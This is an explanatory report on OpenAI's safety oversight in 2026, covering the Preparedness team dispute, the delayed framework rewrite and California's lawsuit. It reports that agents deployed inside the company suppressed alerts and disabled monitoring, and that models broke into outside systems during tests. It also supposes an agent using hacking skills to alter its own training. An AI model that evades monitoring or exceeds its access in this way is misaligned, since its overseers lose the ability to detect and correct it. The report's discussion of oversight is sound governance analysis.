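The committee has recently gained some technical expertise. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is joining both the Foundation's board and the committee. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He left OpenAI long enough ago to satisfy the usual cooling-off rules, and he can probably tell when a technical answer doesn't make sense. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

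### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group under its December 2023 framework. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

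In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and split the work among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published this reply.

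The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior specialists handle different risks, but disagree about whether a team still connects them. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI has decentralised the work, and the Safety Advisory Group has to assemble the whole picture from several specialists' reports. According to OpenAI, the work is still centralised because one executive manages all the specialists and can compare what they find.

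Suppose an agent uses its hacking skills to alter its own training. The case involves both cybersecurity and self-improvement. If OpenAI is right, Jain can assign it to one leader and make sure the other hears about it, but if the Financial Times is right, two specialists in different teams have to notice that they are looking at the same problem.

The public facts don't settle the dispute. Scandinaro's move to a narrower job on self-improving AI fits the Financial Times' account, while the common reporting line fits OpenAI's. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in early August, after the reported break-up, so some part of the process was still working. However, TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, so a later version may show whether the post still exists.

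The assessors are not independent in either account. TNW also reported that OpenAI had moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July. If so, the assessors, whether or not they form one team, work in the same part of the company as the people who build the models. Both accounts describe work divided by type of danger, so somebody else would have to compare the consumer app with the API or the coding agents.

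### An unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In the framework, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 28 September it published early guidelines for justifying the safety of a training run in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. By late November it appeared not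 to have published the revised Preparedness Framework.

The model therefore seems to have arrived before the rules OpenAI had expected to write for it. Delay had some merit, because the company was learning quickly from its incidents and a hasty rewrite might soon have been wrong. It had also strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. But the Safety Advisory Group needs agreed criteria most when a model is unusually dangerous. If the group objects that a safeguard is too weak, and the only published standard is one the company has called outdated, management can more easily treat the objection as a matter of opinion.

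A developer can avoid this by making the new rules a condition of release. The example developer's board could decide that no model moves to a higher danger level until the committee approves the criteria for that level. In an emergency, the committee could approve temporary criteria that lapse after 90 days.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

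Bonta's office claims that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and "without proper oversight". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also quotes Bonta blaming an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

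Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that any oversight body should cover internal use.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and the new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He added that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office.

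Pusateri's first point is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests. But a problem that other companies share could still result from poor oversight at each of them. Whether OpenAI's oversight was poor depends partly on facts the public doesn't have, such as what the Safety Advisory Group knew about the test environments and whether anyone asked for its advice. If the case goes far enough, the court may order OpenAI to hand over the group's records.

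The suit could also make developers more reluctant to publish bad news, because Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. But saying nothing has legal risks too. Bonta complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", and his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.
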